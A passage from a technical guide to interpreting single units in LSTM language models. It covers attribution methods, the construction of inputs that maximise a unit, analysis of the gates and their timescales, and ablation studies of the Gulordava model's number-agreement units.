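This estimates how much the unit's value would change if x_j shrank to zero, assuming the change is linear. That assumption is poor when the gates or tanh are near their limits. For example, if a unit's value is tanh(y₁ + y₂) and two tokens each contribute 2, the value is 0.999. Removing either token's contribution would only lower it to 0.964.

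| Method | Score of each token |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.003 |
| Deletion | 0.035 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | 0.500 |
| Average over both orders of adding the tokens | 0.500 |

The two tokens are responsible for the whole value, but the gradient is almost zero because tanh is almost flat at 4. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The scores add up to the difference between the unit's values on the two inputs, but they depend on which neutral input the analyst chooses. Recording c instead of tanh(c) removes one source of flatness, but the gates can still cause it.

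### Contextual decomposition

The operation in the last row of the table is central to a method designed for LSTMs. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) splits every cell state and hidden activation into a part β that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part γ that involves anything else.

```
c_t = βc_t + γc_t        h_t = βh_t + γh_t

L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]
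```

The function L gives the share of tanh(y₁ + y₂) due to y₁. It averages the effect of adding y₁ first and the effect of adding it second. With three or four terms, it averages over more orders. The gates' σ is split in a similar way.

1. Choose a phrase and set all β and γ to zero.
2. At each token, divide the input to each gate and to the candidate into four pieces: the current token, the phrase's part of the previous hidden activations, the rest of those activations, and the learned constant.
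3. Use L to turn these pieces into shares of the gate's value, or of the candidate's.
4. Multiply out f_t c_(t−1) and i_t g_t. Add a product to βc if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a constant. Add everything else to γc.
5. Split tanh(c_t) in the same way and multiply both parts by the actual output gate, which gives βh and γh.
6. Continue to the last token.

Murdoch and colleagues multiplied the final βh by the output weights to find the phrase's effect on a prediction. To explain a single unit, the analyst can stop before this multiplication and read that unit's entry in βc or βh.

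Contextual decomposition also scores phrases and interactions between words. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a negative restaurant review, the other methods in the comparison rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Subtracting the scores of "not" and the phrase it negates from the score of the full expression isolates the effect of the negation. For a single unit, the same subtraction would show whether two tokens affect its activation only in combination.

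The supporting experiments for contextual decomposition used sentiment classifiers, and the results were good but uneven. One test used passages whose sentiment opposed that of the whole film review, and measured from 0 to 1 how well each method's scores separated positive passages from negative ones. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, deletion (setting the word's vector to zero) 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. For single words in Yelp reviews, an earlier decomposition method agreed slightly better than contextual decomposition with a simple linear model's word weights (0.56 against 0.52). These tests reward scores that look right to a reader or match a simpler model, which doesn't guarantee that the scores describe the LSTM correctly.

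Step 4 can understate a phrase's effect on units with long memories. When a later token helps to hold the forget gate open, that token's share of the stored value moves from β to γ. Suppose the gate stands at 0.99, but only 0.60 of that comes from the phrase and the constant. After five tokens, 95% of the stored value is still in the cell, but only 8% is credited to the phrase. The opening mark would therefore seem to contribute almost nothing to Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell. Jumelet and colleagues changed the rule so that a phrase keeps credit for its information when other words only control the gates, which suits this kind of unit better.

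They applied it to the Gulordava model and found that some predictions did not come from any token. The learned constants alone favoured the correct verb form 98.8% of the time on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun, but never on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. The model defaulted to a singular verb and needed evidence from the subject to predict a plural one. A single unit could similarly have a high value unless something lowers it, and searching its top passages for a trigger would then be useless.

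However, the split depends on conventions. Murdoch and colleagues always added the constant first when averaging over orders, which attributes more of the state to it. On simple singular sentences, the subject's contribution without the constants favored the right verb 7.7% of the time under that rule and 69.7% when Jumelet and colleagues averaged over every order. Their overall conclusions held under both rules, but so large a difference suggests that the exact shares are unreliable. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes more generally that the method can't compute exactly what one word contributes, because words interact nonlinearly. The two parts always add up to the real state, but there is more than one way to divide it. Replacing the phrase and rerunning the model is a sensible way to confirm a large β.

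### Building an input that maximises a unit

All of these methods start from an existing passage. Another approach is to search for the input that activates the unit most. In image networks, researchers do this by adjusting an image's pixels along the gradient. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually, because no token is halfway between "horse" and "motorbike". Researchers can adjust the word vectors instead, but the results may not correspond to words. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018), the average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest real word's vector was only 0.24.

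Their solution was the Gumbel-softmax, which starts with a blend of words and gradually forces it towards a single choice.

```
p_t = softmax(x_t)
q_t = softmax((log p_t + n_t) / τ),   with each n = −log(−log u), u random between 0 and 1
```

1. Give every vocabulary word an adjustable score at each position t. These scores form the vector x_t.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities p_t, add the random noise n_t, and compute the sharpened weights q_t.
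3. Feed the model the average of all word vectors, weighted by q_t.
4. Change the scores in the direction that raises the unit's value, leaving the model's own weights alone.
5. Repeat while lowering the temperature τ, then take the highest-scoring word at each position and run the model on those words.

Taking the largest entry of q_t amounts to drawing a word at random from p_t, so the search can cover different words and still use a gradient. The temperature controls how much the input mixes words together. If two words differ by 1 in log p_t + n_t, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1.

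Poerner and colleagues rebuilt Imaginet, so this network was also a GRU. Most of their published examples concern the projection layer, which turns the GRU's state into predictions, rather than the recurrent units. They tested the recurrent units in groups because optimising a single one was too easy to be a useful test, as tanh soon reaches its limit. On average, the constructed inputs activated their targets more strongly than the best corpus passages did in both layers of both pathways.

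| Output | Best five words in the corpus | Constructed five words |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |

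The misspellings come from Imaginet's vocabulary. The constructed input for the visual output contains no function words, which suggests that "a" and "and" in the corpus passage did not contribute to the activation. For "umbrella", the search kept "under an", so the language model seems to use those words. For "race", the constructed input mixes horses with motorbikes while the corpus passage mentions only a horse, so the corpus evidence may be incomplete. But this compares one passage with one constructed input, and a list of the top twenty passages might have included motorbikes too.

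In an LSTM, the search result would depend on whether the search maximizes the hidden state h or the cell state c. The search could not push h above 1, as in the GRU, but it could keep increasing c by repeating one trigger.

### Using corpus passages and constructed inputs together

Poerner and colleagues counted a higher activation as a better description of the neuron. This measure is reasonable for testing the search, but it favours constructed inputs by design. No caption would contain the list "Fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", and a unit's response to it may be a poor guide to what the unit does in ordinary text. Corpus passages are natural, but they contain many irrelevant words and can't reveal a response to something rare or missing in the corpus.

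Later methods try to build inputs that read more like text. Thompson and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time and subtracted a penalty for unlikely text from the activation. They studied a neuron in the transformer Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". Their search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. At a similar level of fluency, the constructed inputs scored 1 to 1.5 higher than the top passages from 500 million tokens. For random directions in the model's activation space, however, passages from a 100-million-token scan did slightly better than constructed inputs that had to be reasonably fluent.

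The maximum alone doesn't show how the same neuron behaves at lower values. Many unrelated prompts gave it values up to 5, and it responded mainly to example phrases only above that. The search was also unreliable, with 60 random starts reaching maximum values between 2.4 and 10.2. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) tested similar methods on transformers and found that they still don't reliably produce text that is both fluent and strongly activating.

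It seems best to begin with the corpus, because one pass through it serves every unit, while each constructed input needs its own search. Truncation and replacement can then reduce the top passages to the tokens that matter. For the few units worth more work, the analyst should run the search from many random starts and test the words it finds in ordinary sentences. For the "race" output, one could compare the scores for captions about motorbikes nearing a finish line with those for matching captions about parked motorbikes. If the racing captions score clearly higher, the corpus passage missed a real use. If only the constructed list scores high, the search has probably just combined weak triggers that never occur together.

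## Explaining a unit's activation by its gates

A unit's gates and candidate values show how it reached its current value, because together they determine every change in its cell state. For example, if a unit's value is high at the end of a quotation, they show whether the unit stored that value at the opening quotation mark and kept it, or added most of it over the last few characters. Replacing tokens and rerunning the model shows which tokens the activation depends on, but doesn't distinguish these two cases.

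Software libraries usually return only c and h, so the analyst has to recompute the gates from the inputs, the saved hidden activations and the model's weights. The analyst can easily check the recomputed gates by testing whether f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t reproduces the saved cell state at every token.

### The cell state as a weighted sum

The update rule defines each cell state in terms of the previous one. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, expanded the rule until only gates and candidates were left. For a unit that starts from zero:

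```
c_1 = i_1 g_1
c_2 = f_2 i_1 g_1 + i_2 g_2
c_3 = f_3 f_2 i_1 g_1 + f_3 i_2 g_2 + i_3 g_3

c_t = sum over j = 1 … t of  i_j g_j × (f_(j+1) × f_(j+2) × … × f_t)
```

Each term is the amount the unit added at token j, multiplied by the fraction that remains after every later forget gate. If the unit starts at a nonzero value, there is one more term, which is that value multiplied by all the forget gates.

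Suppose a unit's cell state is 0 before the phrase "farmers near the old". The unit adds −0.72 to its cell state at "farmers" and 0.03 at each later word. The table shows how much of each amount, rounded, is left at "old" if the forget gate stays at 0.98 and if it stays at 0.5.

| Token | i | g | Written | Left if f = 0.98 | Left if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| farmers | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.720 | −0.678 | −0.090 |
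| near | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| old | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Cell state | | | | −0.589 | −0.038 |

With the forget gate at 0.98, the cell holds about −0.59, nearly all from the noun. With the gate at 0.5, only an eighth of the noun's contribution is left, and the three small positive amounts cancel more than half of that. The noun's term is then 240% of the total, so reporting the terms themselves is better than reporting percentages. The input gate and the candidate are identical in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at what they add to the cell would miss the difference.

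The sum shows when the unit wrote a value and how much of it survived, but not why the gates and candidates had the values they did. For example, two units could both stay at 1.0 throughout a long quotation. One has its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0, so it keeps what it stored at the opening mark. The other has f = 0.6, i = 0.5 and g = 0.8, so at each character it loses 0.4 and writes 0.4, and 99% of its value comes from the last ten characters. Those characters may be ordinary letters that don't indicate a quotation, in which case the candidate stays at 0.8 only because the layer's hidden activations, which may include the unit's own, carry forward the information that the text is inside a quotation.

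The analyst can split the sum inside the candidate into the part from the current input, w_g · X_t, and the part from the previous hidden activations, u_g · H_(t−1). If the hidden activations supply most of the sum, the analyst also has to explain the units with the largest products of weight and activation. The sum inside each gate can be split the same way.

Levy and colleagues tested how much LSTMs need hidden activations in the candidate by training models without them. They measured perplexity (prediction error, where lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of about a million words. Their larger standard LSTM scored 78.8. A version whose candidate was a linear function of the current token alone scored 76.0, and one whose gates also ignored the hidden activations scored 82.9. A version without gates scored 126.1. So a model can do well even if each candidate depends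 on only one token, which would make the weighted sum much easier to interpret. But these models were trained separately, and an ordinary LSTM may still use the connections they lacked.

Levy and colleagues also compare the sum to attention in transformers. Both compute a weighted sum over earlier tokens, but each LSTM unit has its own set of weights. The weight on a given token can only fall as the model processes later tokens, so a unit can't recover a value that its forget gate has erased. An older token can still have a larger weight than a recent one if the input gate was nearly closed at the recent token.

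### From the forget gate to a half-life

If the forget gate stays at f, the fraction of a stored value left after n tokens is f multiplied by itself n times. Setting this equal to one half gives the half-life:

```
fⁿ = 0.5        n = ln(0.5) / ln(f)
```

| Forget gate | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 |
| 0.999 | 692.8 |

Small differences in a forget gate near 1 greatly affect how much of its value a cell keeps over a long span. The quotation cell in Karpathy and colleagues' example would need a forget gate of about 0.997 to keep half of its value over 230 characters, unless it rewrote the value along the way. With a forget gate of 0.99, it would keep only 10%.

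*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different measure, T = −1/ln(f), which is the time a stored value takes to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.72). The half-life is 0.69 times T. The derivation assumes that the input is zero after the value is stored and that nothing flows back through the hidden activations. The forget gate then depends only on its learned constant b_f, so f = σ(b_f).

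Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, use the same relation to choose a model's starting constants. For a memory of about T tokens, they recommend a forget gate near 1 − 1/T and an input gate near 1/T, so the forget constant starts at ln(T − 1) and the input constant at −ln(T − 1). For 100 tokens, the forget constant starts at about 4.6. They let training change these values, partly because a rare event may require a sudden change in the rate of forgetting.

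Real text violates the half-life formula's assumptions of zero input and a constant forget gate. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that later analyses under more general conditions still found that the forget gate plays the main role in setting the timescale. This supports using the gate to compare units, but the half-life is still approximate for any single unit. When Mahto and colleagues estimate timescales from text, they put the unit's average forget gate into the formula. Suppose a unit's gate is 0.99 for nine tokens and 0.01 at the tenth, repeatedly. Its average is 0.89, which gives a half-life of about 6 tokens, but the unit keeps 91% of its value over nine tokens and then loses almost all of it at the tenth. For a particular passage, it is better to multiply the actual gate values.

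Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, measure a unit's speed without natural data. They isolate one unit from a trained LSTM, keeping its weights, then suddenly raise its input from 0 to 1 and record how long its output takes to settle. This separated fast units from slow ones in a network that read handwritten digits pixel by pixel. The size of a unit's response also helped predict how much damage removing it would do, though not in a network trained on protein sequences. None of their networks was a language model, and the method would probably work less well on one. In the Gulordava model, for example, isolating a unit would disconnect its gates from the hidden activations of the other 649 units in its layer.

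### Recognisable gate patterns

Reading the gates and the candidate together can reveal what sort of job a unit does. These are four simple patterns to look for.

| Pattern | Input gate and candidate | Forget gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | large write at the trigger | closes at the next token | open at the trigger |
| Switch | large write at the trigger, then almost nothing | stays near 1 until the span ends | mostly open |
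| Counter | nearly the same write at each counted token | stays near 1 | can vary |
| Silent store | large write at the trigger, then almost nothing | stays near 1 | nearly closed until the value is needed |

A detector and a switch can have identical values at the trigger, so the analyst has to look at the tokens that follow to distinguish them. Finding out what turns a switch off is also useful. A forget gate that closes at the closing quotation mark erases the value in one step, while a write of the opposite sign cancels it and may leave a remainder.

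When a unit stores a value without outputting it, the output gate shows where the value first becomes available to the rest of the model. The best-known example of storing and holding information in a word-level model comes from Lakretz and colleagues' gate traces for units that carry grammatical number, which the next section covers.

Few units match one row exactly. A unit may act as a switch in dialogue and as a detector elsewhere, and a gate value of 0.6 fits none of the patterns. The labels are useful as hypotheses because each predicts how the gates should behave in a new passage.

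### How a unit counts

Counting is the pattern with the clearest theory. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, show that an LSTM unit whose gates are at their limits of 0 or 1 can add to a total, hold it or reset it.

| Operation | i | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
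| Hold | 0 | 1 | any value |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 0 | any value |

The total can keep growing because c has no fixed limit. In a GRU, one gate sets both how much of the old value stays and how much of the new one enters, which keeps the state between −1 and 1. A GRU could still count in smaller steps, but only by keeping its gates at precise intermediate values, which is harder to learn and less stable.

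Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter, and the LSTM generalised well up to 256. A plot of its cell states shows a value that rises through the a's and falls through the b's. When the task was extended to equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, two of the LSTM's units acted as counters. On random test strings, the LSTMs were right 100% of the time on the two-letter task and 98.6% on the three-letter task, while the GRUs were right about 87% of the time on both.

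The LSTM failed on longer strings because its gates were never fully open or closed. If a unit adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts only 0.98 for each b, the total is off by 1 after 100 of each. Forgetting causes a larger error. If the forget gate stays at f and the unit writes the same amount, i g, at every token, the cell state levels off at i g / (1 − f). A unit that writes 1 each time with a forget gate of 0.99 reaches about 63 after 100 tokens and never passes 100, so it behaves more like a fading average than a counter.

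This affects how to describe Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell, whose value falls with each character. The cell could be subtracting a small constant amount from c each time, or it could be writing nothing and forgetting a constant percentage of c. Both would look similar in coloured text, but the gate values would show which is happening. The difference matters on unusually long lines, where c would pass zero only if the cell were subtracting.

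Models trained on real text can also develop counters, at least when the text marks its structure explicitly. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, trained one-layer word models on newspaper sentences. When the text had brackets around each phrase, one unit's cell state c had a correlation of 0.998 with the nesting depth, changing by about 1 at each bracket. The unit's output h tracked depth poorly because the output gate kept varying, and tanh would compress high totals even with that gate fully open. Counters are therefore easier to find in c than in h.

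When the brackets had labels such as noun phrase or verb phrase, no single unit tracked the depth of one phrase type as completely. The near-perfect counter therefore shows what an LSTM unit can learn when the text marks every change in depth, which ordinary English rarely does.

### How often gates are open or closed

Karpathy and colleagues plotted the fraction of time each gate spent saturated across whole test sets, counting values below 0.1 and above 0.9 separately. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and they called those units "nearly perfect integrators". No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no unit ignored its past and worked in a purely feed-forward way. If that holds elsewhere, pure detectors will be rare, and most units that look like detectors will keep some trace of earlier tokens. No output gate was always open or always closed.

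Gates in the first layer spent little time near either limit, while many gates in the two layers above were nearly binary. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and could not explain it.

Gate sharpness varies between LSTMs. Shibata and colleagues' model had sharp gates even though it had only one layer. When they trained it on raw text without brackets, its forget gates were close to 0 or 1, more often 1, and the amounts it added to the cell states were close to −1, 0 or 1, so the cell states clustered at whole numbers. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, found the opposite in a German–English translation model. Most input and forget gates in the decoder's first layer were around 0.5, and they concluded that gate values are "not that meaningful" compared with what the design intends. That fits the diffuse first layer in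 Karpathy and colleagues' models, but Shibata and colleagues' result means that being in the first layer can't fully explain why gates are diffuse. The models also differ in task and token, and Shibata and colleagues' gates receive the previous cell state as an extra input, so it's hard to say what makes gates sharp.

Li and colleagues then trained LSTMs with random noise that pushed the input and forget gates towards 0 or 1. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity improved slightly, from 57.3 to 56.1, so good predictions didn't require half-open gates. Pushing the output gates in the same way worsened performance. They suggest that the model needs finer control over what it outputs than over what it stores.

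Saturation has two problems as a description of a single unit. The limit of 0.9 is low for a forget gate, since gates above it can have half-lives from under 7 tokens to many hundreds. The fraction of time a gate spends above the limit also leaves out the order of events. A gate that closes at every tenth token and one that closes for 100 tokens in every 1,000 are both open 90% of the time, but the first can hold a value for 9 tokens and the second for 900. Recording the lengths of the open stretches would fix this.

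*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) repeated the saturation plots on a 15-unit GRU that solved arithmetic expressions. Some units held their old values more of the time as the expressions got longer, which suggests that the saturation statistics depend on the text as well as on the unit. Hupkes and colleagues found the plots hard to interpret and used classifiers instead.

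### Do gates encode grammar?

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, looked directly at gates for grammatical information. They trained word-level LSTMs with 64 units on up to 16 languages and compared gate, c and h values with features such as part of speech, case and the word's role in the sentence. Some gates had clear preferences. One forget gate in the French model and one input gate in the Portuguese model were most active at determiners (words like "the" and "a"). In the English model, one unit's h was active at prepositions in phrases such as "into the Muslim world" but not in verb phrases such as "spill over", and some gates behaved similarly.

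They chose these examples by eye and noted that not all units had an interpretable pattern. To compare the components more systematically, they trained simple classifiers to predict each word's features from all 64 values of one component. The input and forget gates generally gave the best results and the cell state the worst.

This seems to conflict with Giulianelli and colleagues, who could decode the number of a sentence's main verb better from the cell state c than from the gates. The likely reason is that the two studies tested different kinds of information. Qian and colleagues mostly tested features of the current word, which feeds directly into the gates but is only the latest addition to a cell state that also holds information from earlier words. By contrast, the model has to store the number of a subject that appeared several words back. If this is right, the gates are a good place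 to look for a response to the current token, and the cell state is better for anything the model has to store.

Consistent with this explanation, some cell states were strongly correlated with the number of words read so far, but no gate was. A unit that adds the same amount at every word must have gates that barely change, so correlating only the gates with position would miss it.

Qian and colleagues found no strong correlation between gates and a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The highest correlation for any gate in seven languages was 0.34. However, they averaged all 64 gates before calculating the correlation, which could hide one gate that tracked depth well.

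The word vectors may also partly explain the good classifier results. The models started from pretrained vectors that already placed grammatically similar words near each other, and every gate is a simple function of the current word's vector. Hupkes and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on gates may pick up features that the network never uses. Qian and colleagues include a partial control, a sentiment model with the same kind of pretrained vectors. Its part-of-speech results were clearly worse, so training on word prediction seems to matter. But this comparison covers all 64 units together, and it doesn't show that the French forget gate helps the model handle determiners.

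### Why an open gate is not evidence of meaning

An open gate only lets a value through, and the value may be close to zero. An input gate of 0.95 with a candidate of 0.02 adds 0.019 to the cell. A forget gate of 0.99 preserves nothing if the cell state is zero. An open output gate can release a large value that later weights multiply by almost zero. The amount that passes, such as i g or o tanh(c), is more informative than the gate alone.

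A gate can also be open for reasons unrelated to the text. Its value exceeds 0.9 whenever its weighted sum exceeds about 2.2, so a learned constant of 3 is enough if the other inputs cancel out. Tallec and Ollivier note that earlier work recommended starting the forget gate's constant at 1 or 2, which puts an average gate at 0.73 or 0.88 before training. A forget gate that is open everywhere may therefore mostly reflect its starting settings. One that is usually open but closes at full stops is more interesting, because something in the text has to change it.

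Even a gate that changes reliably with a feature may be responding to something else. Determiners are very common and usually come before a noun, so a forget gate that opens at them might be responding to frequent words in general or to the likelihood that a noun will follow. Testing the gate on rare determiners and on common words that aren't determiners would help separate these explanations.

To test whether a gate's response to determiners matters, the analyst can rerun the model with the gate fixed at its average value whenever the input is a determiner. If the cell state and later predictions hardly change, the gate's preference for determiners has little effect. If the cell state changes but the predictions don't, the gate controls what this unit stores, but the model either doesn't use that information or also stores it elsewhere.

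## Removing units to test their role in grammatical agreement

Ablation tests whether a unit affects the model's predictions. The analyst fixes the unit's activation, usually at zero, and measures the errors the model then makes. This test is needed because a unit can respond reliably to a feature and retain that information for many tokens without affecting predictions. Much of this work on LSTMs uses grammatical agreement because the correct verb form is easy to score and can depend on a subject several words back.

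### The ablation procedure

1. Choose a task with right and wrong answers. For agreement, give the model a beginning such as "The boys near the car" and compare the probabilities of "greet" and "greets".
2. Measure the intact model's accuracy, separately for each type of sentence.
3. Fix one unit's activation at zero at every token and rerun the same sentences.
4. Restore that unit and repeat with the next one.
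5. Compare each unit's effect with the effects of the others. For a set of units, compare it with random sets of the same size.

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the correct form gets a higher probability than the incorrect one, so it can miss partial damage. If ablation changes the probabilities of the correct and incorrect forms from 0.030 and 0.010 to 0.021 and 0.019, the answer still counts as correct. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) therefore also uses the correct form's share of the two probabilities, which falls from 0.75 to 0.53 in this example.

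At step 3, fixing c at zero has the same effect on the rest of the model as fixing h at zero, because h is zero whenever c is and the rest of the model receives only h. The choice matters if the change lasts for only one token, because zeroing c permanently erases the stored value, while zeroing h only prevents the rest of the model from receiving it at that token.

Setting a unit's activation h to zero can do more than remove the information it carries. Suppose h is −0.8 after singular subjects and 0 after plural ones. Fixing it at zero gives the rest of the model the same value as a plural subject would, so it can cause errors on singular sentences but not on plural ones. Suppose another unit stays near −0.8 whatever the text. It carries no information, but zeroing it shifts the inputs to every gate in its layer and may still cause errors. Replacing its activation with its mean would avoid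 this, because it removes only the variation. However, the first unit's mean could be −0.4, a value it never takes in real sentences. Running both versions takes little compute, and a result that appears in only one of them needs an explanation.

### What to compare the damage with

Removing units can harm a model regardless of their function, so without a control, a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what they do. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) show how much a control matters in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a study of seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 English grammatical phenomena, they selected the units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then zeroed those units and tested the model on new sentence pairs.

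| Share of units removed | Accuracy drop, selected units | Accuracy drop, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1% | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 5% | 15.17% | 12.72% |

The largest drop in performance came from removing 5% of units, but removing as many random units caused a drop more than four-fifths as large. The smaller sets give much clearer evidence that the selected units have a special role. Removing the selected units also caused larger drops than removing random ones when Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the units' activations with their means.

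To test whether units are specialised, units chosen for a different function are a stricter control than random units, many of which may do little in any task. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the units most involved in hierarchical grammar with those most involved in artificial rules based on word order, and with random units. Removing the first set reduced accuracy on hierarchical sentences significantly more than removing the second, though not in every model. For an LSTM, it would also help to match the control units to the tested units by average activation size.

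### Removing one unit or several

A unit can contribute to a prediction even if removing it changes nothing, because other units may carry the same information. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) describes an example in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, where six neurons in six layers make words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six moves the probability of the model's preferred word up or down by 0.42 on average, from a mean starting value of 0.57. Removing six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged.

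Removing a group of neurons tests whether it is necessary. Shilov and colleagues also tested whether a group is sufficient to perform the function of its layers. They kept the six neurons and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers. The preferred word's probability changed by only 0.08 on average.

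Testing every combination of units is impractical, since a model with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples. In Italian models, Lakretz and colleagues ranked the units by the damage each did when removed alone, then removed the top two together, the top three, and so on up to ten. This takes few runs but would probably miss a group like the six "an" neurons, since none of them ranks high on its own. To find such groups, the analyst needs another source of candidates, such as the units' output weights.

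Removing a unit may also open or close the gates of other units, because every gate in an LSTM layer receives the hidden activations of the whole layer. The damage to performance may therefore differ from how much the unit contributed in the intact network.

### Two units for grammatical number

The most detailed ablation study of an LSTM language model is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. Lakretz and colleagues removed the Gulordava model's 1,300 units one at a time and measured how well the model still matched verbs to their subjects.

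The test sentences came from seven templates, filled from small pools of words such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs. The simplest was "the boy greets the guy". Others put one or more adverbs, a phrase with a name ("near Pat") or a phrase with a second noun ("near the car") between the subject and the verb. The subject and any second noun could each be singular or plural, and each combination had 600 sentences. Fixed templates make it possible to compare sentences that differ only in the feature being tested.

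Removing unit 776 hurt performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 hurt it only when the subject was singular. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Text before the verb | Intact model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
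| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |

Only removing these units consistently brought accuracy close to the 50% chance level when the two nouns differed in number. Removing either had little effect on sentences with at most two plain adverbs before the verb. The damage is therefore specific to one grammatical number and mostly to difficult sentences, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

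The two units have asymmetric effects. When both nouns are plural, removing 776 cuts accuracy to 78.3%, but when both are singular, no removal has much effect. This fits Jumelet and colleagues' finding that the same model defaults to a singular verb. It fits less well with Lakretz and colleagues' explanation of why the intact model does better on "The boys near the car" than on "The boy near the cars". They suggest that when the model has not clearly identified the subject, it defaults to plural verb forms, which are more frequent in English text. The sentences with two joined adverbs show no clear asymmetry, so the templates alone don't establish which default the model has.

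On a test set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues note that this set mixes many sentence types, and they take the result as a reason to use controlled templates. Templates are a reasonable choice for finding out what a unit does, but the natural set is the better guide to how much the model depends on a unit in ordinary text, and by that measure 988 matters much less than 776. If the model does default to singular verbs, it may need 988 only when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb.

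### The gates of the number units, token by token

Before looking at the gates, Lakretz and colleagues worked out how they would have to behave for a unit to keep storing the subject's singular number after a plural noun appears. The pattern for unit 988 in "The boy near the cars greets" is as follows.

| Token | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell state after the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | open | closed, which clears any old value | negative |
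| near | closed | open | negative |
| the | closed | open | negative |
| cars | closed | open | negative |

The output gate has to be open at "cars" because the model predicts the verb there. If the subject is "boys", unit 988's input gate should stay closed at that word, so the unit clears its old value without storing a new one. Unit 776 should do the opposite, storing a value for "boys" and nothing for "boy".

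The recorded gates and cell states, averaged over all the sentences of each type, followed this pattern with one exception. At the token after the subject, the input gate had only partly closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the school teachers", for example, the number depends on the second noun, so if the gate closed immediately after "school", the unit would store the wrong value.

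Units 776 and 988 both store their preferred number as a negative value, and their output weights have matching signs. Their weights to singular and plural verb forms fall into two separate groups, unlike those of the two arbitrary units that Lakretz and colleagues checked. Both number units are in the second layer, so they affect the word probabilities directly.

This pattern also helps explain the ablation results. Unit 988 stores little or nothing after a plural subject, so zeroing it barely affects the model's predictions for those sentences. After a singular subject, zeroing it removes the evidence for a singular verb, and the prediction then depends on the remaining units, which respond to "cars".

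### Ten units with a shorter reach

Removing unit 776 or 988 alone doesn't hurt agreement in simple sentences such as "The boys greet", which suggests that other units also carry number information. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for it there.

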